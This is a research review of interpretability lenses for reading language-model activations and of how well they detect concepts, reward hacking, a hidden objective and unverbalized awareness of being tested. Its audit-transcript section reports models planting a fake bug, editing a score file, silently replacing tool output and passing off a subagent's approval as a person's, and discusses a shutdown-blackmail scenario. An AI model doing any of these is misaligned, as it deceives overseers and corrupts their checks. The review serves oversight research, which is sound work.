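Gurnee and colleagues located the boundaries between groups of layers partly by comparing how J-lens vectors are arranged in each layer. On Qwen3.6-27B, the R-lens developers found four or five groups with J-lens vectors but only two or three with R-lens vectors, so the boundaries depend partly on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues also treat strong amplification of a lens's vectors by the next block of computation as a sign that a concept is widely available to the model. The R-lens developers measured similar amplification for both lenses, which is no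 evidence that the R-lens's early concepts are more widely available than the J-lens's.

The developers report that most of what the R-lens finds early also appears later in J-lens readouts, so the J-lens's early noise may hide few concepts from an overseer in practice. "Against", "Italy" and "physicists" are exceptions, but we can't tell from three examples how often the J-lens misses a concept altogether.

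Yan and colleagues rebuilt the J-lens from the strongest position pairs, and the rebuilt lens also showed the expected concepts in more places than the original did. A tester who finds nothing with one lens should therefore try another before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Concepts with no one-word name

Even a perfect J-lens would have no entry for "photosynthesis" if the vocabulary splits the word into pieces. Phrases have the same problem. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears in J-lens readouts as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and whoever reads the list has to realise that they belong together.

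There is no simple way to build a J-lens vector for a name longer than one token. The J-lens measures how an activation changes the scores of single tokens, but the score of "synthesis" depends heavily on whether the model has just written "photo". To measure the effect on the whole word "photosynthesis", a researcher would first have to make the model produce the word's opening tokens.

The J-lens's recovery rate fell sharply as names got longer on the 126 fact-chain prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used to test this, while the template lens's rate held steady. This suggests that the J-lens's decline wasn't mainly caused by longer names belonging to less familiar concepts, which the model might fail to compute, because that should have lowered the template lens's rate too. The template lens probably wasn't just listing plausible words either, because its swaps of longer names succeeded,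 and swapping irrelevant vectors would rarely change the answer as predicted.

The template lens can also miss concepts that the model uses. If a word is missing from a readout because it was never on the lens's list, or because the developers deleted it, its absence is not evidence about the model. The lens also sometimes shows the final answer in early layers, which may push the intermediate concept lower in the readout.

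The lens can also miss words that are on the list. At the final layer, it left the model's next word out of its top ten a third of the time. Normalising the activation first reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The one-third figure is not a miss rate for unspoken concepts in the middle of the network.

### The oracle lens

The oracle lens works without a preset list of words or phrases. Gurnee and colleagues first trained a model to turn any phrase into an approximate template vector. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases for an activation, with a higher reward the closer a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors came to the activation.

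In tests on Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens sometimes returned phrases that were much more specific than single words could be. When a function deleted dictionary entries while looping over them, one of the phrases was "delete keys while iterating". When a user described taking a painkiller overdose, the phrases included "dosage be toxic" before the model had started its reply.

The researchers think the oracle lens is less likely than a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) to invent details. They first trained the model that turns phrases into vectors, then held it fixed, so it couldn't adapt to details the oracle made up.

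The evidence that the method finds more concepts is still limited. The researchers give nine example prompts, and for two of them they show the best of five attempts, judged by how well the phrases reproduced the activation. On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the activations' variance after a rescaling that gives every direction equal weight. The remaining 69% may include concepts that the oracle didn't name as well as information that has no name. Another drawback is that the method requires training two extra models.

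### The line length that appears only on request

A longer vocabulary can't help if the model uses information without putting it into words. Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case in passages whose lines break at a regular width. To continue such a passage in the same format, a model has to track the length of the current line.

They gave Claude the same passages with each of three instructions, which were to continue the text, to give the length of a line, and to give the first letter of that length when spelled out. They looked for two-digit numbers and number words among the J-lens's top three entries at every token of the prompt. They also swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The table gives the results for one passage.

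| Task | Prompt tokens where a number appears | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | Line breaks at about the right column | Same line break |
| Give the line length | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | More than 20 | F | S |

The pattern held across eleven passages. Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, but numbers almost never appeared when it only had to continue the text. They appeared most often when it had to work out the first letter, even though it never wrote a number in that task.

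The experiment is its own control. The model, the passage and the lens stay the same, so a poor lens can't explain why numbers are missing in one task and present in the others. The vocabulary can't explain it either, because the J-lens could return the right numbers. The instruction changed, which changed whether the model represented the length as a number.

The failed swap in the continuation task is weaker evidence than it seems, because a swap does almost nothing when neither number is present in the activation. Adding a number from the sixties at the strength seen in the other tasks would be more informative. If the line break still didn't move, that would be stronger evidence that the model ignores number words when it wraps text.

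The experiment also doesn't show what the model uses instead. It may store the length in a form that doesn't match any number word, or it may track only how much room is left on the line. Either would be enough to place the line break.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* suggests why a lens might miss some information. If many parts of a model produce and use a concept, it makes sense for them to represent it with the same direction. If one circuit produces a concept and only one other circuit uses it, the two could use a direction of their own instead. A lens built from average effects across many contexts might then fail to detect the concept.

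### Tense without the word "past"

Verb tense gives similar evidence, this time with a direct measurement of the information outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for past tense by subtracting the average activation on other sentences from the average on past-tense ones. They removed the part of the probe in the J-space, using up to 25 J-lens vectors. They did the same for programming language, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 test texts for each property.

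A real past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. Telling the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past produced the opposite pattern. Across the experiment, such instructions typically raised the imagined property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations, while the probe readings stayed within about one standard deviation of normal.

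The six-standard-deviation result shows that the activation contains information about tense, but not that the model uses it. A probe built from past-tense sentences should respond to another past-tense sentence, and it could be detecting something that usually accompanies the past tense. The evidence that the model uses tense information comes from the experiment in which Claude continued a past-tense passage with a word in the right tense, although "past" never appeared in the readouts.

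The researchers found the same thing with other properties of a text. Claude continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", and used "abstained" where a sentence needed a verb for a plural subject. It also matched the passages' register and tone. The names of these properties appeared at few or no positions when Claude only had to predict the next word, but at several when it was asked to name them.

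"Past" is a single token, so the J-lens could have returned it. A tester who listed "past" as the intermediate concept on one of these passages would have recorded a miss, even though the model answered correctly and the lens worked as designed.

### Interpreting an empty readout

When the expected word is missing from the lens's output, the model may still have the information and may even depend on it. The more often the lens finds that kind of concept when it is present, the more a missing word should lower our confidence that the model computed the concept.

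On Qwen3.6-27B, De Schamphelaere and colleagues' J-lens recovered 62.0% of fact-chain concepts and 9.8% of implied themes. Suppose these are the lens's true detection rates, there is an even chance that the model computed a concept, and the lens shows the word 2% of the time when it didn't. An empty readout would then lower the probability that the model computed the concept from 50% to 28% for a fact-chain concept, but only to 48% for an implied theme. The true detection rates are probably higher, because the model may not have computed every expected concept. Even so, an empty readout can be useful evidence about a fact chain but nearly worthless as evidence about a theme.

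An empty readout also applies only to the positions and layers that the tester checked. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by having a model copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and silently working out 3² − 2. In one example, fruit words appeared in the readout at the token "ook" and the answer at "on". When the readout's top ten at a token included one subject, it included the other only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired separate prompts. A tester who read only one of these tokens would usually miss the other subject.

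Extra tasks can also keep a concept out of the J-lens's top five throughout the copied text. When the model had only the sum to do, the answer reached the top five somewhere in that text on 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when the model also had to think about a category such as fruit. Some of the drop may come from the model not doing the sum, since nobody asked it for the answer.

A concept may also drop out of the readout because the model doesn't need it at that moment. When the researchers gave Claude a list of 80 unrelated words, the readout at any given comma showed only about six of the words it had read so far. Older words disappeared, but attention can still retrieve information from the tokens where the model read them. If an early word is missing from the readout at the end of the list, that doesn't show that the model has lost it.

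A positive control makes an empty readout much easier to interpret. In the line-length experiment, the same lens showed the number on the same passage once the question required it. So Claude was probably not representing the length as a number at the tokens checked while it continued the text, though it may still have known the length. An overseer could likewise ask the model directly about a suspected concept and check whether the word then appears in the readout, though the question itself may cause the model to represent the concept.

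### Why tests of nameable concepts overstate coverage

The six prompt sets include only concepts with single-token names, so the recovery rates don't apply to other information a model uses. Suppose a model uses 100 pieces of information on a task. Fifty have single-token names, 30 have longer names, and the model never puts the other 20 into words. If the lens recovers 60% of the first group, 10% of the second and none of the third, it finds 33 of the 100, but the recovery rate on a benchmark built only from the first group would be 60%.

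Nobody knows the real proportions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give a rough idea, because their features don't have to match words. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to each feature's direction and checked whether a few words stood out. They left out features that mainly push the model towards its next token. At the layer with the highest share, only about 15% of the features passed.

The 15% is good evidence that the nameable part is small, but counting features doesn't measure how much of the important content is in it. Many features outside the J-space handle routine details, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or a section heading in an academic paper, so the J-lens doesn't necessarily miss 85% of what an overseer cares about. SAEs also split activations imperfectly, so one feature can mix content from inside and outside the J-space.

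Some important content may well be outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a plan might not appear clearly in the J-lens if its main concept has no single-token name. Line wrapping also shows that a model can act on information throughout a passage without naming it. But wrapping text is a simple, well-practised skill, and a complicated plan might depend more on the J-space.

A better benchmark would include concepts with longer names and information that is visible only in the model's behaviour. Line length is a good candidate because the position of the line break shows whether the model tracked it, even when the readout contains no number. Scores for these items should be reported separately, because an average over all items could look high if most prompts tested concepts like "Mars".

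## Screening for trained-in misbehaviour and awareness of being tested

The tests so far looked for harmless concepts such as "Mars". A lens would be more useful to an overseer if it showed "fraud" when a model is disposed to deceive people. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether the J-lens can do this on two model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Gurnee and colleagues again chose in advance which words to look for.

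### Deception words in a reward-hacking model

Developers often train models to write code by rewarding them for programs that pass automated tests. A model can sometimes earn the reward without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might make the tests report success whatever the code does.

MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on made-up documents describing specific reward hacks, then rewarded it for passing production coding tasks. It learned to cheat on a large fraction of them and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent.

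Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of this model from three stages of training with a baseline that had seen neither the documents nor the coding tasks. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test and asked for code that passes it. They then counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the J-lens's top ten across the middle layers at the start of the response. The table describes the counts when they forced the response to begin with "I" and read the lens at that token.

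| Version | Deception words in the readouts |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Essentially none |
| After the made-up documents | Already substantial |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks | More |
| After safety training | Fewer, but still present |

One prompt asked for a function that checks credit-card numbers with a standard checksum. The baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt". The readouts of the other three versions contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately", although nothing in the request suggested deception.

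The words were common before any reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for cheating. This could be an early warning, since the model later cheated. But documents about reward hacks probably contain many words like "fake" and "trick", and training on them may have made the model more likely to bring up the topic whenever it writes code. A good control would be a model trained on documents that describe the same hacks but condemn them. If "fraud" appeared just as often in its readouts, the counts would reflect the content of the training documents rather than the model's tendency to cheat.

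The later stages are better evidence that the counts reflect a disposition. Reinforcement learning added no documents, yet the counts rose as the model learned to cheat, and they fell when safety training removed some of the misbehaviour.

The counts also depended on where the researchers looked. They were highest at the forced "I" and lower when averaged over the first 20 tokens that the model wrote itself. An overseer can force an "I" in a copy of any conversation, so this position is practical, but another flaw might show up more clearly elsewhere. On prompts that had nothing to do with coding, the J-lens showed no signal in any version, so an overseer who tested the model only with chat questions would have found nothing.

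The lens separated one family of flawed models from its baseline, on the kind of prompt where the researchers already knew that the model misbehaves. The three flawed versions share a training history, so the 40 prompts make the result more reliable for this family but don't show how many other flawed models the lens would catch. I think this evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's plain-language summary, which describes the model's malicious goal as evident in the lens's readouts even when the model wasn't acting on it.

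### "Reward" and "bias" in a model with a hidden objective

Language models are often trained with a separate reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues trained the second model organism to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate or responses that recommend bottled water. Their model panders to these biases and hides this from users.

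Gurnee and colleagues checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 at the start of the response. They used three kinds of prompt. Some were unrelated to the biases ("What is 17 times 23?"), some gave the model a chance to pander to one (a request for a banana bread recipe), and some asked the model about itself.

In the flawed model, the two words appeared consistently on all three kinds of prompt, most often on those that touched on a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline trained without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the flawed model, so on this model the J-lens also did better than the logit lens at detecting a concept that an overseer would want to know about.

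The top entries in the flawed model's readout were mainly words that an assistant might use about itself, such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot". They also included "reward" and "bias", but someone who didn't know what to look for could easily skip over both. Those two words also indicate only the subject of the hidden objective, not that the model adds chocolate to recipes or conceals its reasons.

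The words appear even when the model multiplies 17 by 23, so they are more useful for screening a whole model than for finding the responses that the flaw has affected. A developer could run a few dozen prompts before release and investigate if "reward" kept appearing. A monitor that checks conversations one at a time would flag the unaffected multiplication answer as well as the affected banana bread response.

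### What a blind version would need

Both experiments are still recovery tests, because the researchers knew each model's flaw when they chose the words, prompts and positions. An overseer who doesn't know the flaw would have to check for many possible ones, such as theft or flattery. Each additional word list, layer or token position they check is another chance for a false alarm.

A blind test could work as follows:

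1. One group trains models with various flaws, along with clean models and models that have only read about the flaws.
2. A second group, which doesn't know which model is which, chooses its own prompts and positions.
3. For each model, the second group reads the lens and writes down the suspected flaw, or that it found none.
4. A judge who knows the flaws scores the answers.
5. The judge also scores each answer against the flaws of the other models, to estimate how often a vague answer matches by luck.

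Marks and colleagues built their model for a game of this kind, in which human teams tried to discover the model's objective, but the game took place before the J-lens was developed.

The first step should include several training methods, because the method affects how easily tools can find a flaw. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' scores still varied widely between methods, and the method that made a quirk easiest to find often differed between tools and between model families.

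They also trained new models to imitate the original models' responses. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the imitators, although the imitators showed it about as often. The J-lens and the logit lens had similar trouble with the imitators they were tested on. This may be because the original models learned their quirks from unnatural text, which left traces that the imitators didn't pick up.

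This is a reason to be cautious about the reward-hacking model, which also learned from made-up documents. A flaw that develops by accident during ordinary training might leave a weaker signal. However, the models in this study had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the result may not carry over to large models with serious flaws.

Szablewski and colleagues did not test the J-lens blind either. They scored it and the logit lens on how much probability went to words in the top 100 that were already known to be relevant. They did test activation oracles blind, by having a model that didn't know the quirk name it from the tool's output. For the lenses, they used the fifth step above, scoring each quirk's words on models with other quirks. Many of the logit lens's scores were no better than this control.

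Their tools worked best on the difference between a flawed model's activations and those of the model it came from. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* applies the same idea to backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a hidden trigger. Comparing two models removes much of what they share, but it requires a suitable earlier model. Szablewski and colleagues caution that many frontier models have no natural counterpart that isolates the behaviour being studied.

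### Transcripts from audits

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to transcripts from Anthropic's alignment audits, in which auditors put a model in situations that might lead it to misbehave. The resulting readouts are more vivid than the counts from model organisms, but they are selected examples, and the researchers read them by hand already knowing how each transcript ended.

Four of the examples come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

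| What the model did | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug, planted one and presented it as a discovery | "panic" as it changed course, then "fake" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system it measured | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value without saying so | "hiding", then "secret" |
| Had a subagent approve an action, then treated the approval as a person's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

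An overseer who read the first two transcripts could see the planted bug and the edited file without a lens. The readout adds evidence about what the model represented at the time, which can help distinguish a deliberate act from a mistake. In the first transcript, "fake" appeared in the readout on the verb "add", before the model had written any word about deception.

The tool example shows how easy it is to read too much intent into a single word. "Hiding" appeared before the tool returned its wrong output, so it can't have been a reaction to the error. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which describes tool calls as private.

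In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined a transcript with the same kind of set-up. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations from their natural-language autoencoder (NLA) mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. They concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of the computation supported this by showing that the model relied mainly on an answer it had worked out before calling the tool.

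A readout can also help explain puzzling behaviour. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the model searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored the results and described invented research progress instead. The J-lens readout over the search results showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

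In the best-known example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" in the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. Sonnet attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Any attentive reader would notice the opportunity for blackmail, so "leverage" may show only that the model understood the situation. A monitor triggered by that word would have flagged a model that behaved well.

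These words need a control, just as the expected words in a recovery test do. If "fake" is also common in honest transcripts, because models often read about fake things, it is a poor warning sign. We can't determine how common it is in honest transcripts from six striking examples.

### Scoring awareness of being tested

The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the blackmail scenario, which suggests that the model had recognised it as staged. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's representations of being tested contributed to its good behaviour there, so a safe result on a test may not fully carry over to real use.

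Developers usually measure awareness of being tested by having a second model search the first model's written reasoning for remarks about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives an example of awareness this method can miss. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, so awareness had probably increased.

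Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a simple score from the J-lens. They averaged the log-probabilities that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", subtracted the average for one hundred unrelated control words, such as "recipe" and "guitar", and averaged the result over the middle layers. The subtraction cancels any shift that affects all words alike. If the two test words average −9 and the control words −12, the score is 3. With natural logarithms, the test words are then about 20 times as probable as a typical control word.

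They compared this score with verdicts from an NLA. At the start of every assistant turn in a set of Opus 4.6 audit transcripts, the NLA described the activation in words, and another model judged whether it had described the situation as a test. Out of about 94,000 positions, this method flagged 198 where Opus 4.6's own text hadn't mentioned a test. The researchers then compared the scores at these 198 positions with the scores at 594 of the others.

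The J-lens score separated the two groups with an AUC (area under the curve of hits against false alarms) of 0.853. This means that a randomly chosen flagged position had an 85.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one. The AUC would be 0.5 for a score unrelated to awareness and 1 for a perfect score.

An AUC of 0.853 is good for a score based on two words, but it measures agreement with the NLA, and the NLA can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often make false claims about the text a model has read, though they get its general themes right more often than its details. Claims about awareness can't be checked in the same way, because nobody can observe what the model believes. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests of awareness, the model that judged the descriptions agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, which shows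 that it reads them well but not that they are true.

Small error rates also matter when flags are this rare. If the NLA pipeline wrongly flagged one position in a thousand, about 94 of the 198 flags, nearly half, would be false.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated three checks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used on the NLA. All three change how likely the model is to believe it is being tested, then look for a matching change in the score:

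- **Steering.** The researchers used transcripts in which the model's activations had a push towards the idea of a test or towards that of an ordinary conversation. The average score moved in the expected direction on all six sets of tests. This is fairly weak evidence, since a push towards "test" might raise "simulation" directly, whatever the model believes.
- **Rewritten prompts.** The researchers rewrote test prompts to read like real use while keeping the task the same. The average score fell on all eleven sets, and the fall was statistically significant on eight.
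- **Real use.** Scores on real conversations and coding sessions centred near 1. The highest-scoring tests, which included the blackmail scenario, scored two to three units higher. Of sixteen sets of tests, twelve scored above the coding sessions and ten above the conversations.

I find the rewritten prompts the most convincing of the three checks, because they keep the task the same and leave the activations unaltered. The comparison with real use is less encouraging, since six of the sixteen test sets scored no higher than ordinary conversations. The model may not have recognised those as tests, or the score may have failed to detect that it did. All three checks also rely on averages, so a score could pass them and still be wrong about many individual conversations.

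### Checking the score against a known label

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* avoids the need for the NLA by training a model to signal its own awareness of being tested. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on made-up documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning while still adding the symbol. The symbol labels each prompt without relying on a lens. When told in the system prompt that the conversation was not a test, the model used the symbol less than 1% of the time, so its use of the symbol does depend on the idea of a test.

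The researchers fitted the J-lens to the original model, which had not been trained on the symbol's new meaning, and applied it to the trained one. They tried 22 ways of scoring the readouts, including a version of the two-word score. The table gives AUCs for predicting the symbol from the activation just before the model starts to reason.

| Prompts | Two-word score | Longer word lists |
|---|---|---|
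| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of awareness) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (tests of awareness) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The two-word score was close to chance on most of these prompts. Comparing a longer list of words about tests with a list about real use worked better, but its median of 0.717 comes from picking the best of 22 scores at the best of 11 positions, so it is probably somewhat too high. The BBH figure is hard to interpret because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. The best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.661 and the best activation oracle 0.632. The researchers consider none of the methods reliable.

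The words "fictional" and "simulation" may explain part of the gap between this result and the 0.853 on Opus 4.6. They suit a staged blackmail plot but not a chemistry question, and the trained model mostly recognises questions that look like an exam. It used the symbol on 99.7% of prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but on only 5.0% from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It used the symbol on just 0.2% of prompts in which an agent has an opportunity to misbehave, so we can't use it to test how well the two words work on staged scenarios.

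### From a score to a list of flags

Even if the AUC of 0.853 holds up, the score would be a poor alarm on its own because awareness was so rare in the audit transcripts. An overseer has to choose a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. The hit rate is the share of aware positions that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other positions that do.

The AUC doesn't determine these rates, but we can estimate them by assuming the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold with a hit rate of 80% would then have a false-alarm rate of about 26%. The table applies this threshold and two stricter ones to all 94,000 positions, treating the NLA's verdicts as correct for now. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

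| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 158 | 24,400 | 0.6% |
| 58% | 10% | 115 | 9,400 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 40 | 940 | 4% |

With the first threshold, an overseer would have to read about 155 flagged positions to find one true case. The strictest threshold reduces this to about 25 but misses four-fifths of the true cases. The last row is also the least certain, because it depends on the extreme ends of the curves, where real scores often don't follow a bell curve.

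Precision would be very different on the sample that produced the AUC. That sample had three unflagged positions for every flagged one, so the first threshold would yield 158 true flags and 154 false ones, a precision of just over 50%. The score is equally good in both cases, and precision differs only because the share of aware positions does.

Errors in the NLA's verdicts would change these figures but probably not the conclusion. If the NLA had missed awareness of being tested at another 1% of the positions, and the J-lens score caught 80% of those too, the score's precision would rise from 0.6% to about 3.6%.

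Checking whole transcripts doesn't solve the problem by itself. If an overseer scored 50 positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript whenever any score passed the strictest threshold, they would wrongly flag about 40% of transcripts with no aware positions, assuming independent errors. Averaging the score over many positions would be less sensitive to a single stray word, but could miss awareness that appears only briefly.

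A second filter helps more. Gurnee and colleagues suggest having a language model remove false alarms, such as a flag for "fictional" in a real conversation about novels. If this filter kept 90% of the true flags from the first threshold and 5% of the false ones, about 143 true flags and 1,220 false ones would remain, and precision would rise to about 10%. If it kept only 1% of the false flags, precision would be about 37%.

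These figures assume that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the lens's. A filter given only the same list of words would probably make the same mistakes on conversations about novels. A filter given the transcript has separate evidence, but it could discard true cases in which the text shows no sign of awareness, which are the cases where an overseer needs the lens.

The NLA could also serve as the second filter. It takes much more computation than the J-lens. With the first threshold, an overseer would run the NLA on about 24,500 positions instead of 94,000. This would cut the NLA's computation by about three-quarters but miss a fifth of the cases it would have flagged at all 94,000.

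## Whether investigators find more with the readouts

A flag shows an overseer where to look, but a person or an automated agent still has to work out what the model was doing there. A lens helps with that only if the investigator reaches more correct conclusions with the readouts than without them.

### One investigator with three kinds of readout

Gurnee and colleagues interpreted their audit transcripts by hand, which would be too slow for routine use. So in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they gave the J-lens to an investigator agent, a language model that queries tools and reports its conclusions. They used a test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had built for natural-language autoencoders (NLAs).

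Claude Opus 4.6 was both the investigator and the model under investigation. For each of six transcripts, the investigator received the text and one or more claims about what the model had represented while writing it. It could request a readout at any token before deciding whether each claim was true. Depending on the condition, the readout was the J-lens's top 25 tokens, a set of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features or an NLA's description. Another model scored each answer out of ten, with half the points for correctness and half for the quality of the cited evidence. The researchers ran the investigator ten times on each claim.

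| Transcript | Claims | J-lens score against NLA score |
|---|---|---|
| An email assistant learns of an executive's affair and declines to use it as leverage | 1 | Comparable |
| The model writes a couplet about a carrot that ends in "rabbit" | 4 | Comparable |
| A rigged calculator returns 492, and the model reports the correct 491 | 4 | Comparable |
| The model keeps working out 24 but gives 48 as its answer | 3 | Comparable |
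| A user writes in English, and the model replies in Russian | 3 | 6.0 against 9.9 |
| The prompt rewards even numbers, the user asks for an odd one, and the model answers 42 | 3 | 4.5 against 10.0 |

On the four comparable transcripts, the J-lens investigator did slightly better than the NLA investigator. It did modestly better than the SAE investigator on four claims and worse on one.

One claim about the Russian transcript was that the model had represented the user as Russian from the start of the prompt, before the first culturally Russian cue, the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens at those early positions, so the investigator rejected the claim, probably wrongly. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so it didn't need that cue. This doesn't show exactly when the model began representing the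 user as Russian, but it fits the NLA readout better than the J-lens readout.

On the transcript about even numbers, one claim was that the model registered achieving a hidden goal and suspected a test. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". The investigator called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive", which seems fair for three words that fit the claim only loosely, but the scoring required a more definite finding. This claim alone can't explain the low average, because a zero on it and full marks on the other two would still average 6.7 out of 10.

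The set-up may have made the J-lens investigator too hesitant. The investigator was told that an idea is more credible when it appears across several layers or nearby tokens, but the tool returned only layer 71. Gurnee and colleagues chose this layer to match the NLA. A fair comparison of single-layer tools may understate what the J-lens can do, because it can read every layer with little compute.

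### The answer key and the missing control

The answer key came from findings that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made with NLAs, so an investigator with an NLA was likely to see the same kind of evidence. This may partly explain its scores of 9.9 and 10.0. If the NLA was wrong about a claim, a J-lens investigator who got it right would have lost points.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, however, check several findings in the answer key by other means, so the key is not arbitrary. For the transcript about even numbers, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This supports the finding that the model had represented the reward, but not the finding that it suspected a test.

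The comparison also reports no condition in which the investigator had only the transcript. This matters because a capable reader can often infer a concept from the text. In the transcript about 24 and 48, the model writes both numbers and increasingly frustrated comments. In the couplet, a reader can guess that "rabbit" might follow from the carrot and "grab it", and the transcript includes the ending. An investigator that is the same model as its subject might also guess correctly by considering what it would have done.

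The comparable scores could therefore mean that both tools help a lot or that both add almost nothing. Suppose the investigator scores 9 with either tool. Both are very useful if it would score 5 from the text alone, but add almost nothing if it would score 8.8. The lower J-lens scores on the other two transcripts show that the choice of readout can change the investigator's conclusions, but not that any readout is better than none. On the Russian transcript, an empty readout may have led the investigator to reject a true claim that it would otherwise have left open.

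A text-only investigator could not cite readouts, so a fair comparison should count only the points for correctness. A useful placebo would be to give some investigators readouts from a different transcript without telling them. If they did as well as investigators with the real readouts, the investigators would be finding support for their own guesses in whatever words they received.

### What a reader can answer from the text alone

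In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran a text-only control on Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), two methods that describe activations in ordinary language. They define privileged information as information that we can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's computation on a second prompt, which the model then completes. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations.

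They tested both methods on six kinds of factual question from earlier studies, such as the currency of a country or the sport of an athlete. The text-only model received the original prompt and the question, but no activations. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

LIT beat the text-only model by seven or eight percentage points on Llama's two athlete questions, but on average, access to the activations gave neither method an advantage. A high score on these questions therefore isn't evidence that a method reveals anything about the model's computation.

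Li and colleagues then tested whether a method could succeed just by recovering the prompt. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary model. When they used all the activations at one layer, this was about as accurate as LIT on most of the questions. For example, it named the right currency 82% of the time, against 79% for LIT. LIT might therefore also be recovering the name of the country from the activations and supplying the currency from its own knowledge.

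To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and trained only the target model on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, and LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the shuffled facts the target had learned. In the third version, both the names and attributes were made up, and neither method got any answer right.

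In the opposite test, Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the model that produces the descriptions, but not to the target. A faithful description could not have included facts that the target didn't know, yet LIT answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in the training data the researchers built, so lucky guesses may explain the lower figures, but they are less likely to explain the 45%.

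The methods may have failed partly because the facts were hard to read from the activations by any method. Even a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations got only 18% to 38% of the attributes right. The models were also small, with 8 billion parameters. The experiments still give strong reason to include a text-only control, whatever the size of the model.

A simpler lens such as the J-lens has no factual knowledge, so it can't add facts to its output, but the investigator that reads the output still can. If the J-lens shows "France" and the investigator reports that the model was thinking about the franc, the investigator may have supplied the currency itself.

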